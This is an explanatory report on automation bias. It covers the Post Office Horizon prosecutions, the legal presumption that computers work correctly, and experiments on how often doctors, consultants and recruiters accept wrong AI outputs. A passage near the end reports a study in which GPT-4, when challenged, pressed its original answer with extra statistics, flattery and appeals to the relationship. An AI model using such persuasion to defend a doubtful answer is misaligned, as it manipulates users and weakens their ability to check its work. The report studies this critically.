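Robodebt's targets could clear themselves if they had kept their payslips, but the subpostmasters who ran Britain's local post offices usually had no comparable evidence. They worked under contract to the Post Office, which held them liable for money missing from their branches. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing when it was not.

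Subpostmasters could see the totals on the branch terminal and count the cash in the drawer, but Fujitsu held the detailed records and the information about known faults. A defendant needed to know that a bug existed to prove that it had caused a shortfall. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office knew of defects that subpostmasters could not have seen, and that it did not disclose them to those it prosecuted.

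A change in the rules of evidence made their position worse. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, consulted in 1995 on reversing this. In its reply, the Post Office called the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

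There was a sensible case for presuming that computers work correctly. Nearly every prosecution now involves a computer, and proving each time that an ordinary till or breath-testing machine worked would waste a great deal of court time. But the barrister Paul Marshall, whose criticism Solicitors Journal summarises, argues that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that operators can see most computer errors or have caused them. Horizon's operators had not caused its errors and could not see them. The accused can bring evidence against the presumption, but in the Horizon cases the prosecution held that evidence.

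The Post Office could prosecute people itself, without the police. Before Horizon, it secured an average of six convictions a year against subpostmasters and staff, according to Computer Weekly. Between 2000 and 2015, it secured more than 700, or over 40 a year. Counts of all those wrongly prosecuted are higher, partly because other authorities also brought cases. The computing society BCS (2025) puts the total at more than 900, while the Press Association puts it at around 1,000 in Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*.

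The jump in convictions should have raised the question of whether Horizon was exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden or was wrong. Investigators could have found out by looking for the money, for instance in a suspect's bank account. In the 39 convictions that the Court of Appeal quashed in April 2021, the prosecution had no independent evidence that any money was missing.

Courts had by then accepted Horizon's figures for two decades. Each conviction made a fault in Horizon more damaging to admit, and probably made the next prosecution look safer. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, the independent investigators examining Horizon, and it went on to spend more than £100 million of public money fighting subpostmasters in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The subpostmasters won in December 2019, when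 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause the shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

The judge-led inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published its first volume in July 2025. He found that several senior people knew the version of Horizon used until 2010 could make errors, but that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as quoted in RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that he also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* records that the government had paid about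 £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 claimants by the end of September 2026.

So the Horizon case, too, went beyond overreliance, although it's still unclear when and for whom. The first volume covers the human impact and compensation, and Williams has yet to publish his full account of who knew what. The police are waiting for that account before they recommend charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. At the end of November 2026 they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*. A branch auditor in 2003 may honestly have trusted the figures, but anyone who knew about the bugs and let a prosecution continue without disclosing them can hardly claim the same.

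### Has the presumption changed?

The presumption still appears to be in place in early December 2026, nearly seven years after the High Court's judgment. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on it in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In March 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed abolishing it. Their amendment would have let a court admit disputed computer evidence only if reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. The minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, and the sponsors withdrew the amendment, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

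Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, said in the debate that this left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. He cited a letter from the minister on stricter rules in other countries. France, for instance, requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He noted that courts in those countries had not ground to a halt.

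It is doubtful that procedural rules can change the presumption. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, recorded no discussion of computer evidence in the *Minutes* (2026) of its June meeting. It did agree that its rules could not decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so the same limit may apply. New rules could still force prosecutors to disclose more.

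Abolishing the presumption would not by itself have saved the subpostmasters. A prosecutor willing to hide known bugs might also have been willing to assure a court that the system worked. But someone would have had to give that assurance, and the defence could have questioned them. A harder problem, which Baroness Kidron raised in the same debate, recorded in Hansard, is how people can contest an error without proper access to the system that produced it.

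### What carries over to LLMs

Much of what went wrong in these cases had little to do with the technology and could happen just as easily with an LLM. The captain of the *Royal Majesty* checked one display against another fed by the same receiver, and the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* made the same mistake when he asked ChatGPT to confirm a case it had invented. Robodebt's savings came from removing a check, and an employer can do the same thing by cutting the time staff have to read AI drafts. Complaints are likely to achieve nothing when the organisation that gains from an output also decides whether to investigate it, as the Post Office did.

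Errors in the earlier systems were easier to trace than an LLM's. Averaging was a single rule that anyone could have tested with a calculator before the first letter went out. Once the government accepted that the rule was unlawful, it could identify and cancel every debt that depended on it. Horizon was less predictable because its bugs affected only some branches, but engineers could still trace a bug in its code and records. An LLM has no such rule to look up. When West Midlands Police learned that Copilot had invented a football match, they could not tell from that error which of its other answers were false. An organisation that finds one bad output has to check the rest one by one, which it can do only if it recorded where staff used the tool.

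LLMs also tend to give less warning of errors than earlier automated systems, because nothing marks an invented reference as false. The *Royal Majesty*'s screen showed the letters "DR" for a day and a half, and a better alarm would probably have prevented the grounding.

Outsiders can check some LLM errors, such as invented citations, far more easily than a subpostmaster could check Horizon. They lose this advantage when the model works on records that only the organisation holds, and British policing is moving towards this. In July 2026 the government said it would legislate to let officers use AI to review and summarise evidence, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. Some investigations involve millions of files, so reading them all by hand isn't realistic.

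The presumption fits such tools badly. PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the Ministry of Justice that both section 69 and the rule that replaced it are outdated now that police use systems with uncertain outputs, including generative AI that writes witness statements and crime reports. It makes sense to ask whether a till was working properly, but an LLM can invent a fact while working exactly as its makers built it. A court could therefore accept that the computer was operating correctly without learning anything about whether its output was true.

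Omission errors would be even harder to contest. Prosecutors must disclose material that could help the defence, and Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* gives the example of an innocuous-looking email, among five million documents, whose importance depends on the rest of the case. If the software sets that email aside and no officer reads it, the defence may never know to ask for it.

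## How often do people accept an AI output that is wrong?

Birmingham, Robodebt and Horizon show how much damage a wrong output can do once people accept it, but not how often people accept one, because nobody recorded the wrong outputs that people caught. Researchers can measure the acceptance rate in experiments, where they know which outputs are wrong and can count how often people accept them. The rates range from less than one in ten to more than two in three, and much of that variation seems to come from the task and how the researchers counted.

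### A method from the cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simplified flying task in which they had to respond to gauges and to points on a map. Half of them also had a computer that told them when to act and what to do. The researchers warned this half that the computer sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map never did, so the students could check its advice on the same screen.

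In an experiment reported by Aviation Today (2000), students worked with a computer that handled 88 of 100 events correctly, gave a wrong instruction on six, and gave no alert on another six that needed a response. The students followed the wrong instructions about 65% of the time (commission errors) and missed about 41% of the events the computer failed to flag (omission errors). Students without the computer missed only 3% of the same unflagged events.

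The students with the computer still did better overall. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives their average as about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 for students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the computer was right and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. So a high rate of accepted errors doesn't by itself prove that an organisation would be better off without the tool. If people behaved the same way whatever the error rate, the computer would do more harm than good once it failed in more than about one event in five.

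Professional pilots did no better in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that they could check five other signs of an engine fire. When the system then gave a false fire warning, virtually all of them shut down the engine, Aviation Today reports. Afterwards the pilots said on a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

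### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a well-known experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked on the standard scale, with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

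| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of the inexperienced radiologists' errors on the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were probably their own, because they also misrated about a fifth of the mammograms when the suggestion was right. The table therefore doesn't show that they accepted 80% of the wrong suggestions. Nobody knows how many of the errors were their own, because the experiment did not compare the radiologists' ratings with their performance without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging noted. Still, the gap between the two columns is so large that the suggestions must have had a strong effect.

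A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include that comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes flagged aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely flagged scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled cases wrong.

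Experience therefore seems to help, though not reliably. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an older study of computer-aided detection that found nearly the reverse pattern. With the aid, the share of cases detected rose by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers and fell by 14.5 points among the six best. The best readers had more to lose, since a poor reader who follows a faulty aid may give up few right answers.

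These experiments mostly concern false alarms and wrong labels. AI can also fail to flag a cancer, just as a cockpit computer can fail to alert pilots to a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had failed to flag them. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

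Some of this deference may have little to do with AI. Roy and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people and told some of them that it came from an AI. Wrong advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy whether or not they had been told it came from an AI. An office that accepts a chatbot's errors might also accept a confident colleague's, although a colleague usually writes less in a day.

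### Doctors who had taken a course in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of whether doctors trained to evaluate LLM output still miss its errors. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered what LLMs can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

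The researchers gave half the physicians unaltered recommendations for all six cases and planted errors in three of the six for the other half. Blinded assessors scored the physicians' reasoning, and the average was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if it came entirely from the three with planted errors, the second group scored about 28 points lower on those.

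Even that figure would not be the rate at which physicians accepted errors, because the trial had no group without ChatGPT and the comparison group received good advice. Correct recommendations could have widened the gap between the groups by helping physicians who would have missed a diagnosis alone. The trial does show that a course and the freedom to ignore the chatbot were not enough to protect these physicians. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

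### Counting changes of mind

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) separates people's own mistakes from those they took over from an AI. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw the answer of CORA, an LLM-based system, with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their original answer. The researchers planted no errors in CORA's answers, so its wrong answers were genuine mistakes.

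On average, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Chanda and colleagues also report the reliance measures proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, and their figures are enough to classify all 736 decisions.

| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 corrected, 61 still wrong |
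| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 kept, 17 overturned |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | All still wrong |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 kept, 6 overturned |

Relative AI reliance was 110 out of 171 (64.3%) in the first row, and relative self-reliance was 31 out of 48 (64.6%) in the second. The two add up to about 129%, compared with the 100% that indiscriminate switching would give, so these physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

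Only 17 of the 23 overturned answers count as overreliance. In the other six, the physician dropped a correct answer that CORA had also given, perhaps by mistake or because the cited passages raised doubts.

Those 17 decisions can also be reported as very different rates. They are 35% of the cases in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong, 18% of all 92 cases in which CORA was wrong, and 2% of all decisions. The 18% figure does not count any physicians who had already chosen the same wrong answer and took CORA's agreement as confirmation. Anyone who compares acceptance rates across studies needs to know which of these rates the researchers calculated.

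### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

The physicians' willingness to switch depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched when CORA was right | Switched when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

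Physicians resisted 92% of wrong answers when they saw no supporting citation, but only 34.8% when they saw one. A wrong answer has no genuine support, so the physicians who accepted one with a citation had probably read a passage about the right disease or drug as if it proved the specific claim. Checking a library catalogue could have exposed South Africa's invented journals, but it can't show that a real passage doesn't prove the answer's claim.

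These percentages rest on 23 and 25 decisions, so a single decision changes either figure by about four points. Chanda and colleagues' margins of error run from 17% to 53% for wrong answers with a supporting citation and from 79% to 100% for those without. The ranges don't overlap, so a real difference is likely, but its size is very uncertain. The direction of cause is also unclear, because the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random and physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who had already accepted the answer may have rated the passage more favourably.

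### Consultants and figures from company reports

In a well-known trial outside medicine, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some guidance on how to use it. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results than those without AI.

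The researchers designed another task, a business case that combined a spreadsheet with interviews, so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants solved it, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. On average, about 19 in every 100 consultants with GPT-4 gave a wrong answer that they would probably have avoided by working alone. The task closely resembled their ordinary work, and the firm uses some versions of these tasks to screen applicants.

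The trial used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so it is a poor guide to current models, which would probably solve the case. The general problem may remain, though. Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that AI has a "jagged" frontier, meaning that of two tasks that look equally hard to a person, an AI may be able to do one and not the other, so people can't easily tell when to be suspicious.

Whether people notice an error also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people through an online platform to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared the values by hand. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

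Participants accepted 18% of the values that contained something like a mistyped digit and about 23% of those that came from the wrong year or category in the table. They accepted 69% of the errors they could catch only by understanding the rules about which emissions count, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

The 69% may reflect confusion about the rules more than trust in the AI. One correct value, from a table by the technology firm BlackBerry, also required an understanding of the rules, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. The others rejected a right answer, which is underreliance. Like the mammography experiment, this one had no group working without AI suggestions, so there is no way to tell people who trusted the AI from people who couldn't do the task. The difference matters to employers because telling staff to be more sceptical won't help those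 who don't know the rules.

Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one. As mentioned earlier, this group corrected fewer errors, but it also rejected fewer correct values. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though accuracy did not differ between the groups in the researchers' fuller statistical model. The extra work seems to have made people more willing to accept values, whether right or wrong.

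### What happened with real patients

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial whose results seem to contradict laboratory findings. The trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in two busy hospitals in western China. Two thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which wrote a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report for about 15 seconds on average before seeing the patient. Consultations with patients who had used the chatbot on their own were 28.7% shorter than those without it.

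The researchers then looked for signs that specialists were adopting the chatbot's assessments. Using notes from 876 consultations, they trained a program to tell which patients had a chatbot report, but it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant difference in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments that doctors recorded. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

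That is a fair conclusion about wholesale copying, at least in this set-up. The researchers put the reports on the patients' phones specifically so that doctors could not paste them into their notes. In most offices, by contrast, staff have a draft on the same screen as the document they are writing.

The test was also too coarse to detect accepted errors. Suppose 5% of the reports contained a wrong diagnosis and doctors adopted half of those. Only one set of notes in 40 would then be wrong because of the chatbot, and its wording might look normal. Doctors' notes agreed with the reports on the diagnosis in about two thirds of cases and disagreed in only a few percent. In the rest, the doctor had written nothing to compare. We would expect high agreement whether the chatbot was usually right or the doctors usually went along with it.

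Breast screening offers a better test of whether such errors add up to harm. MASAI, a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, compared screening with AI support against the usual reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, reports that screeners with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual method. If relying on the AI had made radiologists miss many more cancers, more should have appeared between screening rounds. The rate of cancers appearing between rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

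The trial is compatible with the findings of Dratsch and colleagues, because radiologists in Sweden may well have accepted some wrong AI readings but benefited more from the right ones, as in the cockpit experiment. Still, the trial suggests that the mammography figures are not a reliable forecast of what happens in a screening programme. Sánchez reaches a similar view of the wider literature, in which the evidence that reliance on AI impairs doctors comes from single studies or from designs with serious limits.

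### Why laboratory rates don't carry over to the office

Experimenters need enough errors to measure, so they plant many. Wrong outputs made up 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' main set, half of the outputs shown to the group with planted errors in the Pakistani trial, and four in seven in the scored part of Beck and colleagues' experiment. Cancer is also far more common in some experiments than in real screening. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer, whereas the Swedish screeners found cancer in about one woman in 200.

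Experiments in which the AI is often wrong can understate how readily people accept a wrong output at work and overstate how many errors get through. Suppose the AI is wrong in 30% of cases in an experiment, and participants accept half of the wrong outputs. Errors then get through in 150 of every 1,000 cases. At work, the tool might be wrong only 2% of the time, and staff who rarely see a mistake might accept 80% of the wrong outputs. Only 16 errors would then get through in every 1,000 cases. Better models should therefore reduce the number of accepted errors, though they may also make each remaining error harder to catch.

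The artificial setting can also raise or lower the figures. Participants may be careless because their mistakes harm nobody, or more careful because they know researchers are studying their answers and they usually have only one task to do. Written cases remove some ways of catching an error, since a doctor can't examine a vignette or order another test. Chanda and colleagues also told their physicians not to consult colleagues or textbooks, so the cited passages were almost the only evidence they could use. In a clinic, some would have looked further and others would not have had the time.

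Experiments with simulated systems have a different problem, because the researcher chooses the errors. Participants can check a wrong mammogram category or a figure from the wrong column against what is on the screen. When Copilot invented a football match for West Midlands Police, the officer had no other information on the question, and experiments that always show the right answer on screen do not reproduce that situation.

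The largest difference may be that in most of these experiments participants had to look at each output and judge it. Laboratory rates therefore leave out everyone who skips the review or, like many readers in Birmingham, doesn't know there is an AI output to review.

No study has yet measured how often people accept wrong AI outputs in ordinary work. That would require a random sample of the outputs staff received, a record of what they did with each one, and independent evidence of which were wrong. Tao and colleagues had the first two for several hundred patients, from the chatbot's reports and the doctors' notes, but did not follow the patients long enough to learn which diagnoses were right.

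## Why do people stop checking?

In many of these experiments, participants accepted a wrong output even though the evidence against it was in front of them. They may have been paying attention to something else, or thought a check was more trouble than it was worth. They may also have noticed no sign that anything was wrong, or learned to trust a system that usually works.

The evidence for all of these explanations is less direct than it seems. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people using conversational AI and found that nearly all measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether they doubted it or tried to check it. A study that records only final decisions can't distinguish someone who checked and missed the error from someone who never checked.

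### Competing tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automation complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency sets in when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a council officer might answer the phone as well as approve letters drafted by an AI. Her attention will tend to go to the phone, because it keeps ringing if she ignores it. She could stop reading the letters closely and see no problem for weeks, because most of them are fine.

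Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on similar processes. If so, a person can have contrary evidence on the screen and still give it too little attention to change her mind. This may explain why the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they knew of five other signs to check.

Complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Similarly, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. Part of the reason may be that practice with a system that is usually right mostly teaches people that it is usually right, and that instructions to be careful don't reduce their workload.

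The conclusion about training now looks too broad. Blanchard and colleagues describe later work by Cabrera and colleagues in which people caught more errors, in three kinds of task, after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. A general instruction to be careful doesn't help people identify which outputs need attention.

### What a check is worth, and to whom

Even people with time to check may decide, more or less consciously, that it isn't worth the trouble. A check pays off for a person when

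p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss this person would bear if the error got through, and c is the time and effort she spends on the check.

Suppose an analyst uses an LLM to summarise contracts. A serious error appears in 2% of the summaries, and checking a summary against its contract finds 80% of those errors. The check takes ten minutes, worth £5. An error that gets through costs the firm £10,000 but costs the analyst only about £100 in embarrassment and rework.

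| Whose loss | Loss from an error | Value of a check | Cost of a check | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's | £100 | £1.60 | £5 | No |
| The firm's | £10,000 | £160 | £5 | Yes |

Skipping the check makes sense for the analyst, but it costs the firm £155 on average each time. She would start checking if an error cost her more than £312.50, or if a check took about three minutes instead of ten. A quicker check helps only if it still finds errors. Asking the same chatbot whether its summary is right takes seconds, but it may catch almost no errors, in which case the check is worth almost nothing however much is at stake.

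People don't do this sum explicitly, and their behaviour depends on their guess at p, which may be far from the true rate. That may help to explain why fines have not stopped lawyers from filing invented cases. If a lawyer thinks the chance of an invented case is one in a thousand, checking to avoid a $5,000 fine is worth only $5 to her, even if she is certain that the court would notice. The risk to her reputation makes checking worth more, but she could still easily decide that looking up every citation isn't worth an afternoon.

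Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether the effort and benefits of checking affect how people use AI. Across five experiments, 731 people from an online platform had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, usually with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Suggestions take more work to check in bigger mazes, and people with no other help accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones.

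Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could check it by following the line. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which took a lot of effort to solve alone. When the researchers instead wrote the route out in words ("left, up, right" and so on), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation.

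In the version that made errors most obvious, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, and an office tool could rarely offer it, because a system that can mark exactly where its answer goes wrong can usually give a better answer.

The researchers then gave 114 people large mazes, with a bonus of one cent for each correct answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher, but the researchers estimated that the highlighted route had more than twice the effect of the larger bonus. Making checks easier may therefore reduce overreliance more than raising the stakes, at least when the stakes are this small.

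Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable result of how people think. Overreliance fell when checking became easier or better paid, which counts against a fixed bias. But their participants had only one task, and everything they needed was on the screen. A council officer with a ringing phone may never weigh up whether to check, and Parasuraman and Manzey's account seems to fit her better.

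### Wrong answers that look right

Readers should think an output more likely to be wrong when something about it looks odd. Human writers who don't know something often reveal it through vague wording or a missing date, but LLMs often give no such hint. Blanchard and colleagues note that correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent and confident, and that people seldom ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. Without a prompt, readers assume the same low chance of error for every output, including the wrong ones.

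Explanations can make this worse. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues that the review describes, when answers came with explanations, people rated them more highly, asked fewer follow-up questions and relied more on the wrong ones. The highlighted route in the maze experiments helped because it exposed the error, whereas a paragraph of reasons may only make an answer feel complete. Citations usually work better because they make checking easier, although a genuine source that doesn't support the claim can mislead, as apparently happened with the dermatology physicians.

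Users would get a useful signal if a model declined to answer when it would otherwise have to guess. To measure this, a tester can ask the model factual questions and set aside those it answers correctly. The model's guessing rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

A guessing rate measures how often a model answers when it doesn't know the answer, but it is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose one model knows the answers to 90 questions out of 100 and guesses on 60% of the rest. It gives 96 answers, and 6 are wrong. Another model that knows only 60 and guesses on 10% of the rest gives 64 answers, 4 of them wrong. About 6% of each model's answers are wrong, despite the very different guessing rates.

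If a model nearly always declines to answer when it doesn't know, the fact that it answered is some evidence that the answer is right. An answer is much weaker evidence if the model guesses more than half the time when it doesn't know. People used to a cautious model may therefore check too little when their employer switches to one that guesses more, especially if the screen looks the same.

### Arguing with the chatbot

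Some people do become suspicious of a chatbot's answer, and then ask the chatbot about it. Researchers at Harvard, MIT and Warwick studied Boston Consulting Group consultants who did this while using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants and found that GPT-4 argued harder for its original answer when challenged. It first produced more supporting statistics. If a consultant persisted, the replies turned to apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, and then to a wider mix of arguments and appeals to the relationship.

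Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, while Walsh describes 72 consultants as having tried to validate GPT-4's output. If the 72 were part of the 244, about 70% of the consultants never challenged the model. For most offices, that would matter more than how the model replied to those who did.

The study is better evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of how its replies affected people. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, told Walsh that users accept the output because they are persuaded or "beaten down enough", but a list of rhetorical tactics doesn't show how many consultants gave in because of them. The e-learning researcher Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business case may have had no correct answer, so defending a recommendation could be reasonable. He also thinks the model did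 what its makers designed it to do by imitating how people respond when asked to justify an answer.

A newer model might agree with a user who objects, but its agreement would be no better as a check, because the reply still comes from the system whose answer is in doubt. The user has still spent ten minutes on the exchange and may well feel that she has checked the answer.

### Does better AI make people careless?

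The best-known evidence that people check less as AI improves comes from an experiment on recruiters by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who also led the trial with consultants described earlier. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a mathematical model much like the inequality above, in which a recruiter receives an AI's recommendation and can either follow it or work out the right answer for certain. She works it out only when the chance that the AI is wrong is large enough to justify the effort.

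Suppose a recruiter values avoiding the effort of investigating a CV a tenth as much as a correct decision. If the AI leaves a 12% chance of error on every CV, she investigates all of them and gets every one right. If a better AI leaves an 8% chance, she investigates none and gets 92% right, so it saves her effort but leaves her employer with worse decisions.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI, and others had one that was right about 75% or 85% of the time. He told them how accurate their AI was and let them practise with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

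| AI | Followed its recommendation | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |

In the table, recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those without AI and did slightly better. Only the group with the weaker AI stood out, taking ten seconds longer. The table therefore doesn't support the usual summary that good AI made the recruiters lazy and their decisions worse. Nor does it support the claim in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, that they did worse even than recruiters without AI.

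The accuracy result is also fragile. Recruiters with the weaker AI had a one-point lead in correct decisions, which could easily be chance. The lead is clearer only on a scale that also counts the recruiters' confidence, and even there it is borderline significant. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result on time. He also points out that the recruiters read different descriptions of the two AIs. One had performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the other "well" with "some", so the wording may have mattered as much as the accuracy.

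Collins's strongest objection is that the better AI would have scored 85% if the recruiters had just followed it. Based on Dell'Acqua's averages, in every 100 applications recruiters accepted about 7 of the AI's roughly 15 wrong recommendations and rejected about 18 of its 85 right ones. Most of their mistakes therefore came from relying on the AI too little.

The same arithmetic suggests that recruiters accepted only about one of the weaker AI's 25 wrong recommendations, which is hard to believe, since they were right 72% of the time on their own. Recruiters who ignored that AI would have agreed with it about 61% of the time by chance, assuming their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes, and that is more than the 53% in the table. Either the recruiters were very good at spotting the AI's errors or there is a problem with the measurement. The experiment suggests that people follow a system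 more when they believe it is more accurate, but it is weak evidence that better AI leads to worse decisions.

### Errors that nobody sees

Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how often their AI was wrong because he told them. Office workers have to estimate the error rate from the errors they notice, and they notice few if they rarely check. Suppose the analyst from the earlier example reads 200 contract summaries in a year, of which about four contain a serious error. Her chance of finding no errors all year is about 4% if she checks every summary and about 73% if she checks one in ten. If she found none, she would probably overestimate the tool's reliability and check even less the following year. A client or another department might eventually discover an error, but they may not trace it back to her summary.

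People who do find errors can overreact. Psychologists have found that people often lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, a reaction they call algorithm aversion. Two colleagues using the same tool may therefore form opposite opinions of it, because one checked and found mistakes while the other never checked.

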